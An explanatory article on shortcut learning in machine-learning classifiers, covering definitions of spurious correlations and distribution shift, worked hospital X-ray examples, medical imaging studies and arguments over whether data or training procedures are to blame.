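# Shortcut learning as a hidden training fault that changed conditions expose

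## What a shortcut is and how changed conditions expose it

Shortcut learning is a failure of machine learning in which a model gets the right answers during development by using a cue that merely accompanies them. The models take an input, such as an X-ray, and return a label, such as "pneumonia" or "no pneumonia". Developers train such a model on examples whose labels they know, tune it, and test it on further examples from the same collection, which together make up the development data. If most of the pneumonia images in the collection also carry the marker of one X-ray machine, the model can score well by detecting the marker, but it then fails at a hospital where the marker is unrelated to the diagnosis. The marker is a shortcut, which is a cue that predicts the label in the development data but whose link to the label does not hold elsewhere. A stable feature is one that predicts the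 label across settings, as the visible signs of a disease generally do.

Students of animal behaviour knew the problem long before engineers did. Clever Hans, a horse that seemed to understand human language, was responding to his questioners' facial expressions and could not answer without seeing their faces. Rats in an Oxford laboratory appeared to find their way through a maze by fine differences of colour, until the researchers controlled for the smell of the paint. In *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks*, Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020) retold the rat story to argue that many failures of neural networks, previously reported one by one, were a single phenomenon. Parts of it already had names, including dataset bias, the Clever Hans effect and learning under covariate shift. The paper added a way to place shortcuts among the rules a model might learn. Some rules do not fit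 the training examples. Others fit those but fail on fresh examples from the same source, which is overfitting. Shortcut rules work on both sets of examples but fail on data from a different source, where the rule the developers intended still works.

Their demonstration uses pictures of stars and moons. In the training pictures, the stars are always at the top right or bottom left, and the moons at the top left or bottom right. A small network learns to sort them and does equally well on new pictures with the same layout. When position no longer matches shape, it does no better than guessing. At least three rules would have worked on the training pictures: sorting by shape, by position, or by the number of white pixels, since the moons are smaller. *Shortcuts*, the same researchers' plain-language version of the paper in The Gradient, adds that nothing in the training set-up gives a reason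 to expect the network to use shape rather than position.

This is also why the usual test misses the problem. Developers normally set aside a random portion of their data and score the finished model on it. This held-out test catches a model that has only memorised its training examples. But random selection gives the test set the same statistics as the training set, and therefore the same shortcuts, so the stars are in the same corners. Any rule that works on that kind of data will score well. To find out whether a model uses position or shape, someone has to test it on pictures in which the two are no longer linked. Pictures with shapes of random size would expose a rule that counts white pixels, but not one that uses position. Held-out testing assumes that deployment data will resemble development data, an assumption that Geirhos and colleagues cite another writer as calling "the big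 lie in machine learning".

Position is the shortcut here, and shape the right answer, because of the solution someone intended, not because of anything in the pictures. Geirhos and colleagues concede that the intended solution is "in the eye of the beholder", and Steinmann, Divo and colleagues (2024) build a formal definition on that point in *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders*. They begin with a task and the set of input features relevant to solving it in the intended way. A correlation between the label and any feature outside that set is spurious, and a shortcut occurs when a model bases its decisions on a spurious correlation. Their running example is a model that sorts birds into land and water species by the background of the photograph. If the developers had wanted it to judge by habitat, the background would be the relevant feature and the bird the spurious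 one.

This definition distinguishes a spurious correlation in the data from a model's reliance on it. Steinmann and colleagues use "shortcut" for the reliance, though it is also common to use the word for the cue, as above. They add that some spurious correlations exist in the world, since waterbirds spend more time near water, while others come from the way somebody collected the data, as when only the waterbird pictures carry a photographer's signature. A machine marker is more like the signature, because its link to the disease would fade across enough hospitals with different machines and habits. Even representative sampling would not remove the link between waterbirds and water.

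### Two cues at two hospitals

An invented example shows how strongly a model can favor a shortcut. Half of a hospital's chest X-rays show pneumonia, and each image has two yes-or-no cues. One is a visible sign in the lung, which agrees with the diagnosis in 85% of cases. The other is the marker of one particular X-ray machine. The staff send most patients with suspected pneumonia to that machine, so its marker agrees with the diagnosis in 95% of cases. The cues are independent given the diagnosis, which means that among patients with pneumonia, the lung sign is equally common whether or not the image has the marker, and the same is true among patients without pneumonia. Geirhos and colleagues describe a similar real case, in which a pneumonia classifier could identify the hospital from a metal token on the scan.

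Log-odds are convenient here because the evidence from independent cues adds up. Half the images show pneumonia, so the starting value is ln(0.5/0.5) = 0. A marker that points to pneumonia adds ln(0.95/0.05) = 2.94, and one that points the other way subtracts the same amount. The lung sign adds or subtracts ln(0.85/0.15) = 1.73. When both cues point to pneumonia, its probability is 99%. When they disagree, the marker outweighs the sign by 1.21, so the probability that the marker is right is 77%.

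The most accurate classifier at this hospital therefore gives the marker's answer on every image and is right 95% of the time. The lung sign can raise or lower its confidence but can never change its answer, and a classifier that used the sign alone would be right only 85% of the time. The fitting was done correctly, and ten times as many images from the same hospital would lead to the same rule. Yi, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *Breaking Correlation Shift via Conditional Invariant Regularizer*, prove that a model can minimise its expected error over the whole development distribution, be nearly perfect there, and still fail once the cue no longer predicts the label.

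At a second hospital, staff send patients to whichever machine is free. The marker now agrees with the diagnosis half the time, so its contribution to the log-odds should be ln(0.5/0.5) = 0, but the model still gives it 2.94. The model's accuracy falls from 95% to 50%, no better than chance, while a model that relies on the lung sign stays at 85%.

A held-out test at the first hospital would have shown none of this, and the wrong model would have scored ten percentage points higher. With 10,000 test images, the standard error on the 95% figure is about 0.2 points, so a bigger test would only have made the developers surer of a number that does not hold elsewhere. The average also hides the fact that the marker-based model is right on every image where the marker agrees with the diagnosis and wrong on all the others. A tester could see this by sorting the images by whether the two agree, but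 would first have to suspect the marker and have a record of it.

The same reversal occurs outside medicine. Tanaka, Tanaka and Hatanaka (2026), in *Shortcut Learning in Feature-Based Algorithm Selection*, trained models to predict which of two optimisation algorithms would do better on a given mathematical problem. Both algorithms use only the order of the values they find, not their size. The researchers stretched and squeezed the values in the test problems without changing their order, so the algorithms behaved exactly as before and the correct predictions stayed the same. The model with access to every feature had an R² (the share of the variation in outcomes that predictions account for) of 0.85 on the original problems but only 0.23 on the altered ones. A model restricted to features that the stretching could not affect looked much weaker on the original problems, with an R² of 0.45,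 but it scored the same on the altered ones.

Real networks seldom rely on one cue as completely as the invented classifier does. In *Right Regions, Wrong Labels*, Achara, Yahathugoda and colleagues (2026) trained models to outline birds in photographs and label them as land or water species. The background matched the type of bird in 95% of pictures in one version of the training data and in 50% in the other. The test pictures were always balanced. One standard network gave the wrong type of bird to 5.7% of bird pixels after training on the 50% version and to 12.6% after training on the 95% version. That is a real loss, but accuracy stayed far above chance. The two-hospital example is best read as the extreme case, in which the shortcut alone decides every answer.

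### Naming the change

A distribution shift is any difference between the statistics of the development data and those of the deployment data. Write P for the probabilities in development, Q for those in deployment, X for the full input, Y for the label and Z for the cue. The change between the two hospitals is a correlation shift, a change in the link between a cue and the label. Yi and colleagues define it mainly by holding Q(Y) = P(Y) and Q(X | Y, Z) = P(X | Y, Z), so that only the link can differ, Q(Z | Y) ≠ P(Z | Y). In the example, pneumonia is as common at the new hospital as at the old one and looks the same on the image; only the marker's agreement with the label has changed, from 95% to 50%. (Holding Q(Y) fixed excludes changes in how common the disease is, which *Adjusted Count Quantification Learning on Graphs* (2025) calls prior probability shift.) Yi and colleagues also prove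 that a model's error rate stays the same under every such shift if its output is independent of the cue given the label. The sign-based model meets that condition, which is why its accuracy stays at 85%.

Two older terms classify these changes differently. In a covariate shift, the distribution of inputs changes but the label depends on the full input as before, so Q(X) ≠ P(X) while Q(Y | X) = P(Y | X). In a concept shift, that dependence changes, so Q(Y | X) ≠ P(Y | X). Some authors also require the distribution of inputs to stay the same, Q(X) = P(X). Gui, Li and colleagues (2022) give this stricter definition in *GOOD*, a set of benchmark tests, but find that they cannot build a changed spurious correlation without also changing the distribution of inputs. They still call the result a concept shift.

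In the hospital example, a patient whose image has a marker pointing to pneumonia but no lung sign has a 77% probability of pneumonia at the first hospital and a 15% probability at the second. The same input therefore calls for opposite answers at the two hospitals, which makes this a concept shift. The mix of inputs also changes, because the marker and the lung sign agree in 81.5% of images at the first hospital and in 50% at the second.

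If the lung sign settled the diagnosis completely, the marker could add nothing to it, Q(Y | X) would equal P(Y | X), and the same change in the marker would be a covariate shift. In *Invariance Principle Meets Information Bottleneck for Out-of-Distribution Generalization*, Ahuja, Caballero and colleagues (2021) distinguish stable features that hold all the information the input contains about the label from those that hold only part of it. They think most human-labelled data has the first kind, because a person who labels a picture of a digit goes by the digit and ignores its colour. The exception they mention is a blurred object, where the person may rely on the background.

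This distinction matters for assigning blame. If the stable features are complete, one rule is right at both hospitals, and a model that misses it has learned the wrong thing by any standard. If they are partial, as in the example, the best rule at the first hospital is a bad rule at the second.

In a variation of this example, the second hospital keeps the first one's habits, so the marker still agrees with the diagnosis in 95% of cases. But its scanner takes blurrier pictures, so the lung sign, as it appears in the image, agrees in only 65%.

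| | Development hospital | New hospital, marker agrees in 50% | Blurrier scanner, sign agrees in 65% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Marker-based model | 95% | 50% | 95% |
| Sign-based model | 85% | 85% | 65% |

This time the sign-based model performs worse, and the marker-based one performs as well as before. A distribution shift exposes a shortcut only if it disturbs the link that the shortcut depends on, so a model can move from hospital to hospital for years without its shortcut being exposed.

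Whether the blur is a concept shift or a covariate shift depends on what counts as the input. If the input is the pair of cues, the blur is a concept shift, because a visible sign is now weaker evidence. If the input is the raw image, a blurred image is a new kind of input, and the change may be purely a covariate shift. Chen and Xia (2026), whose theory in *General Quantification of Covariate and Concept Shifts* covers both readings, point out a further difficulty, which arises here if the first hospital never produced a blurred image. P(Y | X) then has no definite value for such images, so the usual definition can't settle whether it has changed.

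The blur also shows why it is hard to define a shortcut by statistics alone. Tanaka and colleagues call a feature spurious if it carries information about the label beyond the core feature in training and none in deployment. The marker fits this definition at the randomly sorting hospital. But if the blur is so thick that the lung sign agrees with the diagnosis only half the time, the lung sign also fits the definition when the marker is treated as the core feature. Radiologists would reject that classification, because the disease still marks the lung even though the scanner no longer records it.

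Li, Gai and Zhang (2026) report in *Deciphering Shortcut Learning from an Evolutionary Game Theory Perspective* that the field has no unified formal definition of a shortcut and that researchers work with three different ones. The first defines a shortcut by failure under distribution shift, and the blur example shows its weakness. The second counts a feature as a shortcut if its correlation with the label is not causal. But if staff choose the machine because a patient is ill, the illness causes the marker just as it causes the shadow on the lung, so this definition doesn't distinguish them. The third looks for features that tiny deliberate changes to the input can overturn, so it would miss a solid metal token. Steinmann and colleagues' appeal to the intended task is less tidy than these definitions, but it gives the right answer for both hospitals. The marker is a shortcut because the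 developers wanted the model to detect pneumonia and it learned to detect the machine instead.

### In what sense the fault is latent

Engineers who study dependable computing have a vocabulary for defects that do no harm until conditions change. *Basic Concepts and Taxonomy of Dependable and Secure Computing* (Avižienis, Laprie and colleagues, 2004) defines the main terms. A failure is an event in which the service a system delivers deviates from correct service. An error is the part of the system's state that may lead to a failure, and a fault is the "adjudged or hypothesized cause" of an error. A fault is active when it produces an error and dormant otherwise. The input that activates a dormant fault is called its activation pattern.

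In the marker-based model, the fault is the learned rule "follow the marker". It is a development fault because it arose during development. Its activation pattern is an image whose marker does not match the diagnosis. Given such an image, the model computes a wrong score (the error) and gives the doctor a wrong answer without warning (the failure).

A "latent fault" is a defect that causes no failure until some condition activates it. Avižienis and colleagues call this a dormant fault and use "latent" for errors that nobody has detected. Strictly, a shortcut is not latent in the first sense if we consider each image separately, because one image in twenty activates it at the development hospital from the first day.

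No dependability failure occurs at the development hospital, since Avižienis and colleagues define one as service failures that are more frequent or more severe than is acceptable. If the hospital accepts errors on up to 15% of images, the rate that the sign-based model would have, the marker-based model is within the limit at the development hospital, where it errs on 5%, but not at the new one, where it errs on 50%. Its error rate exceeds the limit once the marker agrees with the diagnosis in fewer than 85% of images. The shortcut is latent in the sense that the fault is always present and occasionally active, but its failures stay tolerably rare until a correlation shift makes its activation pattern common. This shift, the trigger, is a change in proportion, so it can't be detected from any single image.

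Calling the rule a fault before the trigger arrives seems odd, because the rule improves accuracy at the development hospital. Compared with the lung sign, it avoids errors on 14.25% of images there and introduces errors on 4.25%, so replacing it with the lung sign would have tripled the error rate from 5% to 15%. At the new hospital, it avoids errors on 7.5% of images and introduces them on 42.5%. If the developers' specification required only accuracy on the first hospital's patients, the model met it. Avižienis and colleagues also allow for this case. If a service meets its specification but is unacceptable to its users, the specification itself contains a fault, which people may recognise only after the damage is done.

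The engineers define a fault as the "adjudged" cause, so people can disagree about which fault led to a shortcut failure. An investigator at the new hospital could blame the training data, in which one hospital's routines had linked a marker to a disease. The investigator could also blame the learning procedure, which used the most predictive cue available regardless of what the developers intended, or the change in deployment, because the model worked until somebody moved it. In the engineers' terms, that change could count as an external fault, but an external fault does harm only where an internal fault, called a vulnerability, already exists. These terms describe the order of events but do not settle which cause to blame.

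The diagnosis matters because different causes suggest different repairs. If the data are at fault, the natural remedy is data curation, which means choosing, balancing, relabelling or altering the training data so that the shortcut no longer works. Engineers would class that as fault prevention. If the change in conditions is at fault, the remedy is deployment monitoring, which means checking inputs, outputs or results after release to detect failure. This is a form of fault tolerance, and it is of little use unless somebody can also stop, replace or repair the model in time. If the learning procedure is at fault, it is less clear which remedy applies. When a model has failed in this way, which diagnosis is right, and does it call for better data or better monitoring?

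## The case for blaming the training data

Some researchers blame the data. In their view, someone assembled a dataset in which a cue happened to correlate with the label, training found the most accurate rule for that dataset, and the new site only exposed a mistake the model already contained. *Combining Feature and Instance Attribution to Detect Artifacts* (2021), a paper on language datasets, has a definition that fits this view. It defines a dataset artifact as a feature that correlates with the label in the training distribution but not in an ideal distribution, which represents the task developers want the model to learn but is usually impractical to sample from. The definition does not refer to a particular model or deployment site, so a dataset can have an artifact before anyone trains on it.

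### The X-ray studies

Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018), in *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, used 158,323 chest X-rays from three American hospital systems: the National Institutes of Health (NIH), Mount Sinai in New York, and a hospital network in Indiana. They knew of no earlier study that had tested such models on images from outside hospitals. They trained one on NIH and Mount Sinai images and measured its AUROC, the probability that a model ranks a random positive case above a random negative one (0.5 is chance). It scored 0.931 on held-out images from the two training hospitals but 0.815 on the Indiana images, which served as an external validation (a test on data from a place or time that supplied no development data).

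The model scored 0.931 on the pooled images but only 0.805 on the Mount Sinai images alone and 0.733 on the NIH images alone. The pooled score was higher because 34.2% of Mount Sinai images had a pneumonia label, against 1.2% at the NIH. A random pneumonia image from the pool came from Mount Sinai about nine times in ten, and a random image without pneumonia came from the NIH about eight times in ten, so a model can rank most such pairs correctly from the hospital alone. Ranking patients only by their hospital's pneumonia rate scored 0.861.

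Networks easily identify which hospital a scan came from. One that Zech and colleagues trained to do this was right on 99.95% of NIH images and 99.98% of Mount Sinai images. The metal tokens on the scans helped, but the network didn't need them. On average, 36 of the 49 regions in an NIH image were each enough to identify the hospital with at least 95% certainty.

The study's most useful evidence on the question of blame comes from an experiment that changed only the data. The researchers drew five sets of 20,000 patients, half from each hospital, and kept pneumonia at 5% overall while changing how the cases were split between the hospitals. They trained a network on each set and tested all five on the same Indiana images.

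| Pneumonia rate, Mount Sinai / NIH | AUROC, held-out test | AUROC, Indiana |
|---|---|---|
| 9.9% / 0.1% | 0.899 | 0.641 |
| 9% / 1% | 0.860 | 0.650 |
| 5% / 5% | 0.739 | 0.732 |
| 1% / 9% | 0.807 | 0.703 |
| 0.1% / 9.9% | 0.849 | 0.683 |

The more strongly the hospital predicted the disease, the better the network did on the held-out test and the wider the gap between that score and its score at Indiana. When the hospitals' disease rates were equal, the gap nearly disappeared. The improvement at Indiana, from 0.641 to 0.732, is less certain, because only 39 of the images there showed pneumonia and the confidence intervals overlap. In the original data, where the rates had not been engineered, the pooled model did slightly better at Indiana than models trained on one hospital alone (0.815 against 0.725 and 0.756), so the shortcut mainly inflated the held-out score.

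COVID-19 research soon provided a clearer example. In *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2020) rebuilt a type of detector that many teams were then publishing. Its 408 positive images came from a repository compiled from scientific figures and websites, and its 112,120 negative images came from the NIH. Any systematic difference between the two sources therefore matched the diagnosis perfectly, which the researchers call worst-case confounding. They built a second collection entirely from one region of Spain, expecting it to be less confounded, and tested each collection's models on the other. AUROCs fell from 0.992 and 0.995 on held-out images to 0.76 and 0.70 on images from the other collection.

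The researchers swapped the left/right markers between a positive and a negative image to find out which cues the models used. The predicted log-odds of COVID-19 for the negative image rose from −13.86 to −0.01, or from about one chance in a million to about even. For the positive image they fell from 10.00 to 4.37, which is still a probability of almost 99%, so the marker was a strong cue but not the only one. Swapping random patches of the same size had much less effect.

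DeGrave and colleagues also tested two explanations that would have shifted the blame away from the training data. A smaller network and a logistic regression had just as large a gap, which counts against the idea that large networks pick up stray cues too easily. The gap also remained when the researchers counted a Spanish image as positive only if a radiologist had noted signs of COVID-19. This tested whether the task itself had changed, since the Spanish positives came from laboratory tests and might show nothing on the X-ray, while images printed in journals usually do show something. In Physics World's *Machine-learning models that detect COVID-19 on chest X-rays are not suitable*, Janizek said that a model's architecture had limited impact, whereas changing the data and collecting better data had "a very sizable impact". The researchers acknowledge that their test of simpler models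 is limited, because they trained every model to minimise its average error, while earlier work linking model size to shortcuts had used a different, reweighted form of training.

The hip-fracture study is harder to interpret. In *Deep learning predicts hip fracture using confounding patient and healthcare variables*, Badgeley, Zech and colleagues (2019) trained and tested models on 23,557 hip X-rays from Mount Sinai, about 3% of which showed a fracture. The models identified the scanner that took an image (AUROC 1.00) far better than they detected fractures (0.78). Hospital variables such as the scanner, the department and the urgency of the order predicted fractures at 0.89 without any image. The researchers then tested the image model on patients with and without fractures who were matched on other variables. Matching by age and sex made little difference (0.76). Matching by symptoms and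 body mass as well lowered the score to 0.67, and adding the hospital variables lowered it to 0.52, about chance.

Another hip-fracture model, by Gale and colleagues, scored 0.99 with or without matching, although there were fewer variables to match on. Badgeley and colleagues attribute the difference to both data and design. Gale's team had twice as many training images, a fracture rate of 12% and more careful labels. Their system also cropped each picture to the hip joint and examined it at 1,024 pixels a side, while the Mount Sinai model shrank the whole X-ray to 299. The Mount Sinai model then reduced each image to ten numbers that captured the largest differences between images, and the scanner was the best predictor of eight of the ten. Those numbers may have kept little information about fractures, a possibility that gives some support to those who blame the learning procedure.

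Researchers found all of these failures through testing, not through known harm to patients. The pneumonia screening was a simulation, and the hip study used old records. DeGrave told his university's computer science school, the Allen School (2021), that clinical use of the COVID-19 models was probably "rare or nonexistent". At least one, COVID-Net, had reached several hospitals, but it was unclear whether anyone used it in patient care or only for research.

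### Identical machines

Newer networks have the same weakness. According to *Prevalence calibration as shortcut mitigation* (2026), large pretrained image models need fewer examples and perform better overall but "do not solve the shortcut learning problem". The typical loss at a new hospital is smaller than the X-ray studies suggest, though. *Assessing the generalizability of artificial intelligence in radiology* (Suleman, Mursaleen and colleagues, 2025) reviewed six studies of CT and MRI models and found a median fall in AUROC of about 0.03. But one fracture detector's specificity, the share of healthy patients it correctly clears, fell from 94% to 70%. The paper also cites an earlier review in which 81% of 86 algorithms did worse on outside data, nearly a quarter of them by 0.10 or more. These figures include losses from all causes, such as older patients or different scanning protocols,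 so they don't measure how common shortcuts are.

The clearest recent experiment concerns photoacoustic imaging, in which laser pulses make tissue give off ultrasound that shows, among other things, how much oxygen the blood carries. *Photoacoustic device fingerprints induce bias in deep learning models* (Bender, Knopp and colleagues, 2026) examined four machines of the same make and model. Each left its own traces in the images, from broken sensors, electrical noise or differences in the laser. A five-step correction removed most of the visible traces from two of the machines' images, but a network could still identify the machine perfectly (AUROC 1.0). When the network saw only a patch covering about 1% of the image, it still scored 0.98 if it had all the wavelengths.

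They then trained networks to detect peripheral artery disease, a narrowing of the arteries that supply the legs, in 295 people. By choosing which people to include, they could set the correlation between machine and disease anywhere from −1 to 1. At zero correlation, the network did about equally well on both machines and on every test set. When trained at −0.5, it did well only on test data with a correlation at least as strong in the same direction, and its score fell steadily as that correlation weakened or reversed. At full correlation, its answer depended entirely on the machine, and maps of the regions it relied on showed an arc of electrical noise. A second type of network showed the same pattern.

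Bias was already visible at a correlation of 0.25. If half the people are ill and each machine scans half of them, the machine matches the diagnosis in 62.5% of cases, a far weaker link than the 95% in the invented hospital. Chance alone can produce a link this weak in a small study. The two machines in the disease experiment were different versions of the same scanner model, however, so part of the effect may come from the version rather than the individual machine. *Shortcut learning leads to sex bias in deep learning models* (Knopp, Bender and colleagues, 2025), an earlier paper from the same group, traced a bias to patients' sex.

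### The argument and where it can be denied

The case for blaming the data has three steps.

1. The link between cue and label is a defect in the development data, and people can find it there before any deployment.
2. If developers remove the link and change nothing else, the failure goes away.
3. Therefore the data are the cause of the failure.

The hospital rule that scored 0.861 without looking at an image is good evidence for the first step, since it needs only a list of hospitals and diagnoses. Finding cues in the images themselves takes more work. *Training certified detectives to track down the intrinsic shortcuts* describes networks that each detect one property of an image, such as its sharpness or contrast. If a detector can separate a dataset's positive images from its negative ones, that property is a potential shortcut. Sharpness and contrast each separated the two groups in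 COVIDx, an early open collection assembled by computer scientists, but not in any of three collections curated by medical professionals. A clean result covers only the cues that somebody thought to build a detector for. Broader auditing tools exist, but Cajas, Marzullo and colleagues (2026) found in *SHORTKIT-ML* that three of their detection methods reported a shortcut every time on data that had none.

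The evidence for the second step comes from Zech's five training sets and the photoacoustic experiment. Badgeley's matching does not support it, because the researchers matched only the test patients and never retrained the model. Whether such repairs work outside controlled experiments is a separate question for trials of data curation.

Those who blame the learning procedure can accept the first two steps and deny the third. If another way of training on the same data also avoids the failure, removing the link shows only that the data were one of the things that had to go wrong. Gale's cropping suggests this, though his team also used different data. *Adaptation of Foundation Models in Medical Image Analysis* (2026) describes a cleaner example, in which Zhang left a pretrained model for tissue slides unchanged and added a layer trained to remove information about the hospital from its output.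 The AUROC fell from 0.948 to 0.579 for identifying the hospital but only from 0.982 to 0.961 for identifying the disease. However, the review also warns that a model's features can reveal the hospital without the model relying on it, so this result doesn't prove that Zhang fixed a failure.

Those who blame the change in deployment object to the word "defect" in the first step. Mount Sinai's patients were mostly inpatients, many too unstable to go to the radiology department, and they did have more pneumonia. Part of the recorded difference was an artefact, because the software that labelled the Mount Sinai images counted pneumonia wherever a radiologist mentioned it as a possibility. *Prevalence calibration as shortcut mitigation* points out that a well-calibrated model has to learn a different disease rate for each group if the rates really differ. On this view, the data were right about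 the hospitals they came from, and the model would not have failed if nobody had used it elsewhere.

Defenders of the data diagnosis can reply that Zech's experiment held both rival causes, the network and the training method, fixed. All five models were also tested on the same Indiana images, yet the gap appeared and disappeared with the split of cases. This is a strong argument about why those five models differed, but a weaker one for blaming the data, because an experiment can only find a cause among the things it varies. If the researchers had kept the most lopsided dataset and tried five training methods, they might have found a cause there too.

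### Does every dataset have this defect?

Every large dataset contains accidental cues, so blaming the data may seem to explain nothing. DeGrave and colleagues concede that spurious associations "may arise in any dataset", and Badgeley and colleagues write that all observational datasets have some bias. *Competency Problems* (2021) argues that in complex language tasks every correlation between a simple feature and a label is spurious, because no single word should by itself make one answer more likely than another. Hardly any real collection of text is free of such correlations. *On the Limitations of Dataset Balancing* (2022) adds that a model able to exploit single words can also exploit some combinations of them, so these would need balancing too. Balancing every combination would leave nothing to learn from, since a whole sentence is also a combination of words.

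The best answer, at least for images, comes from the photoacoustic study. Bender and colleagues distinguish a cue's detectability (how easily a network can pick it up) from its utility (how much it helps predict the label). The machines' traces were present in every version of the training data, but they did harm only where machine and disease were correlated. The defect is therefore the correlation, which varies greatly between datasets. A hospital's images can be full of scanner traces and still be sound training data if each scanner is used on the same mix of patients. DeGrave and Janizek therefore advise that every institution in a study should contribute both positive and negative cases. This answer works less well for text, because nobody can list all the combinations of words to balance.

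How far the training data is to blame is also a matter of degree, and it depends partly on the learner. A correlation of 0.25 was enough to bias the photoacoustic models because the machine was very easy to recognise and the disease was hard to detect (an AUROC of about 0.77). Bender and colleagues expect that a stronger correlation might be harmless if the machine left fainter traces or the disease were easier to diagnose. The correlation alone is therefore not enough to tell whether a dataset will cause bias.

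Even careful collectors can miss a correlation between an image's source and its label. Although the Spanish COVID-19 images all came from one region, models trained on them failed elsewhere. The negatives were from one hospital and the positives from several, over different periods. At Mount Sinai, a network could distinguish portable X-rays taken on the wards from those taken in the emergency department without error, and pneumonia was more common on the wards (41.1% against 32.8%). The two departments used scanners from different manufacturers, and one stored its images with the colours inverted. Zech and colleagues noticed this only when they went through the images by hand.

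Some misleading cues would appear even in a perfect sample of hospital records. Doctors treat a collapsed lung by putting a tube in the chest, so X-rays that show the condition often show the tube too. A model that relies on the tube could pass external validation at one hospital after another and then miss a collapsed lung in a patient newly arrived in the emergency department who has no tube yet. Adding X-rays from more hospitals to the training data would not help, because they treat the condition the same way. The developers would need X-rays taken before treatment.

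## The case for blaming the learning procedure

Critics of the learning procedure keep the examples fixed and change how a model learns from them. If the new model ignores the shortcut, the examples already contained what it needed, so it makes little sense to blame the examples or the new hospital. Puli, Zhang and colleagues (2023) argue this in *Don't blame Dataset Shift! Shortcut Learning due to Gradients and Cross Entropy* for tasks in which one feature fully determines the label. In these tasks, a rule based on that feature is correct both before and after the shift, yet a model trained in the standard way can still rely more on the shortcut.

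### A perfect feature that training neglects

In their artificial task, each example has a label y, which is +1 or −1 with equal probability, and an input of 300 numbers:

x = [B·z, y, δ]

The first number is the shortcut z multiplied by B = 10. The shortcut z equals the label y with probability ρ, which is 0.9 in training and 0.1 in testing, and equals −y otherwise. The second number is y, so it is a perfect stable feature. The remaining 298 numbers, δ, are random noise with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The model is linear, so it multiplies each number by a weight, adds up the results and predicts the sign of the total. If it put all its weight on the second number, it would never make a mistake in either setting.

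Puli and colleagues trained this model on 1,000 examples by gradient descent, which adjusts the weights step by step to reduce a measure of error. The model got every training example right but fewer than 40% of the test examples, even after 50,000 passes through the data. The error measure had fallen to about a billionth on the training data, so the optimisation had not got stuck. Accuracy was about 90% on test examples where the shortcut agreed with the label and about 30% on counterexamples, where the two disagreed. The model had classified most of the training data by the shortcut and had fitted the hundred or so training counterexamples by memorising their noise, which does not help with new ones.

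At those rates, the trained model would have scored about 84% on a held-out test with the training value of ρ, while the stable feature alone would have scored 100%. Training failed to learn the right rule even though that rule scores higher on an ordinary held-out test. In the invented hospital, relying on the marker scored higher on the held-out test.

### Why the largest margin favours the shortcut

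Standard training minimises the log-loss, log(1 + e^(−m)), where the margin m is the label times the model's output. The margin is positive when the prediction is right and grows with the model's confidence. The log-loss keeps falling as margins grow and never reaches zero, so training continues to change the weights even after every answer is right. Puli and colleagues rely on a proof by Soudry and colleagues that, when some linear rule fits all the training examples, gradient descent moves towards the max-margin rule. This rule gives every example a margin of at least 1 with the smallest possible sum of squared weights.

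Some simplified arithmetic shows why that rule can favour the shortcut. A weight of 1 on the stable feature gives every example a margin of 1, at a cost of 1² = 1. The shortcut is ten times as large, so a weight of only 0.1 gives a margin of 1 wherever it agrees with the label, at a cost of 0.01. Each counterexample then has a margin of −1, and the noise has to add 2. With 298 noise features, the noise in any example is nearly unique to it and can serve as a name tag. If it were exactly unique, correcting one counterexample would cost about 4/298 = 0.013. With ten counterexamples, the shortcut plus memorised noise would cost 0.14 in total, a seventh of the cost of the stable feature. With a hundred it would cost 1.35, and the stable feature would be cheaper. (The model in the experiment had about a hundred and still relied on the shortcut, so this arithmetic gives the direction of the trade-off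 but not the point where it tips.)

The general theorem applies when counterexamples make up less than a tenth of the training data, there are enough noise features, and B is large enough. Then, with high probability, the shortcut contributes more to the max-margin rule's output than the stable feature does, and accuracy on new counterexamples is no better than chance. Ahuja and colleagues had concluded that standard training learns only the stable feature in such tasks, but their version had no noise to memorise.

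The theorem also holds for models with fewer weights than training examples, so the problem isn't limited to very large networks. This weakens one piece of evidence for blaming the data, which is that DeGrave and colleagues found an equally large gap with a logistic regression. Puli's experiment also used a logistic regression, so DeGrave's simple and deep models may have had the same bias.

### Making the margins equal

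If large margins are the problem, a different measure of error might solve it. Puli and colleagues prove that when there are more examples than features, a linear rule that gives every training example the same positive margin must put all its weight on the stable feature. Any weight on the shortcut would make the margin larger on examples where the shortcut agrees with the label than on the rest, and the noise cannot even out the difference across so many examples.

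They therefore designed a family of losses called margin control. Some of these losses fall as the margin grows to a threshold and rise beyond it, while others penalise large outputs. With one of them, the linear model reached nearly perfect test accuracy on the same artificial data. The proof does not cover large networks, because they have enough weights to equalise the margins in many different ways, so the evidence for them comes from experiments.

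The researchers used three standard benchmarks: the waterbird photographs, celebrity photographs in which gender is a shortcut for predicting blond hair (CelebA), and online comments in which the mention of a demographic group is a shortcut for predicting toxicity (CivilComments). The table gives worst-group accuracy, which is the accuracy on the combination of label and shortcut where a model does worst. None of the methods used information about which examples contained the shortcut, either in training or in choosing the final model. Just Train Twice, an earlier remedy, trains a second model with extra weight on the examples that the first misclassified.

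| Worst-group accuracy | CelebA | Waterbirds | CivilComments |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard training | 57.5% | 69.1% | 60.7% |
| Just Train Twice | 53.3% | 71.7% | 53.4% |
| Margin control, four losses | 70.3–76.7% | 74.5–78.7% | 65.6–67.8% |

All four losses beat standard training on all three benchmarks, without changes to the data. Models trained with them still misclassified between a fifth and a third of the worst group, so better margins correct only part of the failure.

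### Simple features first

An older explanation is simplicity bias, the tendency of networks to learn simple rules before complicated ones. *From the Loss Landscape to Diverse Feature Learning in Neural Networks* (2026) recounts an experiment by Shah and colleagues, who joined a handwritten digit to a photograph of a car or truck. Either image was enough to identify the class, but the networks used only the digit. Larger networks, regularisation and ensembles did not change this. The 2026 work reports a way to find networks that use the photograph.

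Shah's images are weaker evidence against the learner than Puli's task. They included no counterexamples to the digit, so the photograph predicted the label no better than the digit did. Puli's training set had about a hundred examples where the shortcut predicted the wrong label. Simplicity in the usual sense also can't explain Puli's result, because both features are single numbers that a linear model can use directly.

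LaBonte and Muthukumar (2026), in *SGD Provably Prioritizes a Shortcut Spurious Feature in the XOR Model*, prove that a simple shortcut can keep a small network from learning a more complicated rule. In their task, the label depends on whether two inputs match, so neither input is informative alone, while a third input is a shortcut. The network learns the shortcut first and exponentially fast. Once it classifies most examples confidently, training on them no longer moves it toward the real rule. It ends up right on almost every example where the shortcut works and wrong on almost every one where it doesn't. Without the shortcut, the same amount of data would have been about enough to learn the real rule.

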